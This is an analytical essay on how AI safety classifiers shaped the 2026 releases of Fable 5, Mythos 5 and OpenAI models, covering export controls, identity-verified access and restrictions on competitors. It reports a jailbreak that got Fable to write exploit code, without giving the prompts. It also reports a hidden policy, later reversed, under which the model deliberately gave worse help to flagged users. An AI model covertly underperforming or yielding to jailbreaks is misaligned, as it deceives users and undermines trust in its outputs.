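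In August, Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards, instead of launching with almost all biology requests blocked, would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. The team might have finished it sooner if the launch had depended on it, or later without real users, since Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days partly to find and reduce false alarms.

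### The suspension and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if the government withdrew every developer's models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested,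 including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

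The new classifier seems to have helped bring Fable back to market, but it may not have been decisive. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff for joint research and computing power for tests. The less restricted Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations first, with government approval on June 26. For those users, the government apparently cared more about who had access than about how well a classifier worked.

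A common standard for judging jailbreaks might also prevent some suspensions. After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer. The Amazon method would score 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. If governments accepted such a scale, companies could keep models on the market without improving their classifiers.

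### What each release was waiting for

A model reaches the public when the last of several conditions is met. In simplified form,

release date = the latest of (model ready, safeguards ready, computing ready, government agrees).

Better classifiers bring a model's release forward only if the safeguards would otherwise be finished last, and only to the date when everything else is ready. Suppose a company finishes a model on April 1, has enough computers to serve it by June 1, and completes the safeguards on June 9. Completing the safeguards a month earlier would bring the release forward by only eight days, because the company would still have to wait for the computers.

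Government approval was the last obstacle to a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. After spending several weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards, OpenAI released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 news report that the administration had approved a broad launch. Better classifiers would have shortened the 12 days between the limited release and that report only if they had led the government to approve the launch sooner.

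Safeguards mattered more for GPT-6 Astra. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it realised the model might reach this level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that starting with selected organisations also gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity, and that the public version would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks.

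| Release | Limited access | Public access | Known reasons for the wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Early April | June 9 | Safeguards |
| Fable 5 after the suspension | None | July 1 | Export controls, new classifier |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Approved by July 8 | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Due within days | Safety testing, then computing capacity |

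Anthropic was also short of computing power. It expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. Faster progress on classifiers might therefore have sped up the first public release more than it sped up widespread use.

### Faster spread or safer use?

On one reading of this history, classifiers speed up the spread of capability. Anthropic says it would not have put Fable 5 on general sale in June without them. The release gave customers a much stronger model for all kinds of work. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable changed code throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable as for its Opus models, and could spend the income on training even stronger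 models.

Only part of that income is extra, because some customers would otherwise have paid for Opus. The gain from an earlier release is roughly

months gained × (monthly income from Fable − monthly income that Opus loses to it).

With invented figures of two months, $500 million and $300 million, the gain would be $400 million. How much this speeds up later models depends on whether money limits the company. If investors would have supplied the same amount anyway, or if the company can't get more chips, an earlier release does little to speed them up.

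On the opposite reading, classifiers let society benefit from a model that already exists while keeping its most dangerous abilities restricted. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before it had adequate safeguards for a public version, and its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release. Mowshowitz argues that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not unrestricted Mythos, so a user whom the classifiers interrupt 5% of the time is still better off than one who always gets the weaker model.

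Competition also limits what a delay could achieve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release their models without protections against misuse. If that forecast was right, keeping Fable off the market for another two months would have delayed public access to this level of ability only briefly.

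The claim that the model would have been built anyway is convincing for Mythos 5 but weaker for its successors. A company that expects to sell its next model to the public has more reason to pay for training it than one that expects to serve only a few hundred vetted organisations. Reliable classifiers make it more likely that a company can sell to the public, so they could encourage the training of stronger models even if they had no effect on whether Mythos 5 was trained.

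A public release also gives many more people a chance to attack the safeguards. Whether safer use outweighs this risk depends on how well the classifiers withstand those attacks, so a classifier improvement that speeds up a release may also make it less dangerous. The evidence supports the claim that classifiers brought Fable's public release forward by weeks or months, but there is no public evidence that the earlier release brought forward any later model.

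### Evidence that could separate the readings

The most useful evidence would be a company's records of what held up each release and what managers would have done if the classifiers had been a month late. If they would have waited, research on classifiers brought the release forward. If they would have launched with weaker classifiers, the research made the release safer but no earlier. Anthropic's decision in April suggests that it would have waited, though it waited only about two months. It is harder to know what the company would do if good safeguards took a year and a rival launched first.

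Training budgets would help answer the question about later models. If Anthropic had fixed its budget before Fable's launch and didn't raise it afterwards, the early income probably mattered little to the next model. An increase after the launch would be weaker evidence of an effect, because investors might have offered more money because of Mythos alone. Comparing budgets with Anthropic's forecasts of public sales would also show whether the *expectation* of adequate safeguards had influenced spending.

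The suspension is a rough natural experiment because it took Fable away for 19 days for reasons unrelated to customer demand. Anthropic could measure how much income it lost and how many customers moved to Opus 4.8 or a competitor. Customers could report how much their work slowed. If most of them kept working at nearly the same speed with Opus, an earlier release of Fable adds little to what society can do.

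The experiment is limited because Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Nineteen days is also too short to reveal an effect on the training of later models. A longer study could compare companies that had access to Mythos Preview from April with similar companies that had to wait for Fable. Its results would still need careful interpretation, because Anthropic chose its early partners for the importance of their software.

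### Classifiers that hold back competitors

Some classifiers exist partly to slow other companies' capability work. Anthropic's distillation classifier is designed to detect attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said it had already found large-scale attempts to train models this way in authoritarian countries. The resulting models might be nearly as capable as Claude but lack its safeguards.

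Another classifier covers frontier AI development, including designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it worried that Fable could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate protections. The terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

At launch, these restrictions on AI development were hidden. Fable would answer a flagged request with deliberately less effective help instead of visibly handing it to Opus. The system card listed several possible methods, including changing the user's prompt, altering the model's activations and slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

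The policy caused an immediate outcry. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

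Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. If so, the restrictions slow rivals but not the leader. Suppose Fable makes research 20% faster. If a leader working at a pace of 10 and a follower working at 8 may both use it, they speed up to 12 and 9.6, a gap of 2.4. If only the leader may use it, the leader still speeds up to 12, but the follower stays at 8 and the gap is 4.

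This example supports Howard's point about the balance of power, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, which was about developers with weaker safeguards. Restricting those developers could reduce risk even if Anthropic didn't slow down. The leader might also slow down if it faced less competition or benefited less from other laboratories' discoveries. The effect on competitors is probably smaller than in the example, because they can use other models, including Opus.

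Anthropic apologised and reversed the hidden part of the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other restricted fields. The company said it had chosen hidden safeguards so that it could launch quickly with very few false alarms. Attackers can see when they have triggered a classifier with a visible fallback, which helps them learn to avoid it. A visible classifier therefore has to cover a wider range of requests to remain robust, and it will flag more harmless ones.

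Mowshowitz accepted that explanation but still thought the hidden approach had been unacceptable, because even if it affected only 0.03% of requests, far more users would suspect Fable of sabotaging their work whenever an answer looked odd. Mowshowitz thought visible fallbacks on 0.3% of requests would do less harm. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions altogether.

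Research on classifiers can slow capability work as well as speed it up. Methods that detect requests for weapons can also detect a competitor using a model to build a training system, so the developer can block that use. The net effect on the industry depends on how much such restrictions slow outsiders and how much faster the developer moves with its own unrestricted model and the income from its public one.

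The same imbalance appeared in biology. At Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that its protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while most biology requests from the public went to Opus. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* later reported more results from Mythos and Opus models while life science research was still off limits in the company's most capable public model. Anthropic said opening an access programme for scientists was one of its highest priorities.

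### Checking the user instead of the request

A company can also release restricted abilities to users whose identity it has checked. In April, OpenAI added levels of access with different identity checks to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and users approved for the highest level could get a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations.

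By May, the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about a published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a working exploit for it. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for testing but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group with stricter checks, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local service. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so it was more useful to this group largely because it refused fewer requests.

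Identity checks work because a suspicious request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a group in which attackers are rarer. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public is an attacker, compared with one in a million vetted users, and attackers send a certain kind of request 100 times as often as others do. The chance that such a request is harmful is then about 1% if it comes from a member of the public and 0.01% if it comes from a vetted user. A company that blocks requests with more than a 0.1% chance of harm could therefore use the same classifier for both groups and would block only the request from the member of the public.

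This is why Mythos Preview could reach its partners before Anthropic had adequate safeguards for the public. Later versions extended the approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access to its advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes. The Google DeepMind safety plan by Shah and colleagues also includes restricting dangerous models to vetted users.

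For some abilities, checking the user may be the only practical route to release. Professional security testers break into systems with the owners' permission, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. In July, Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking this kind of work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. Reading the request more accurately would not show who sent it or whether they had permission.
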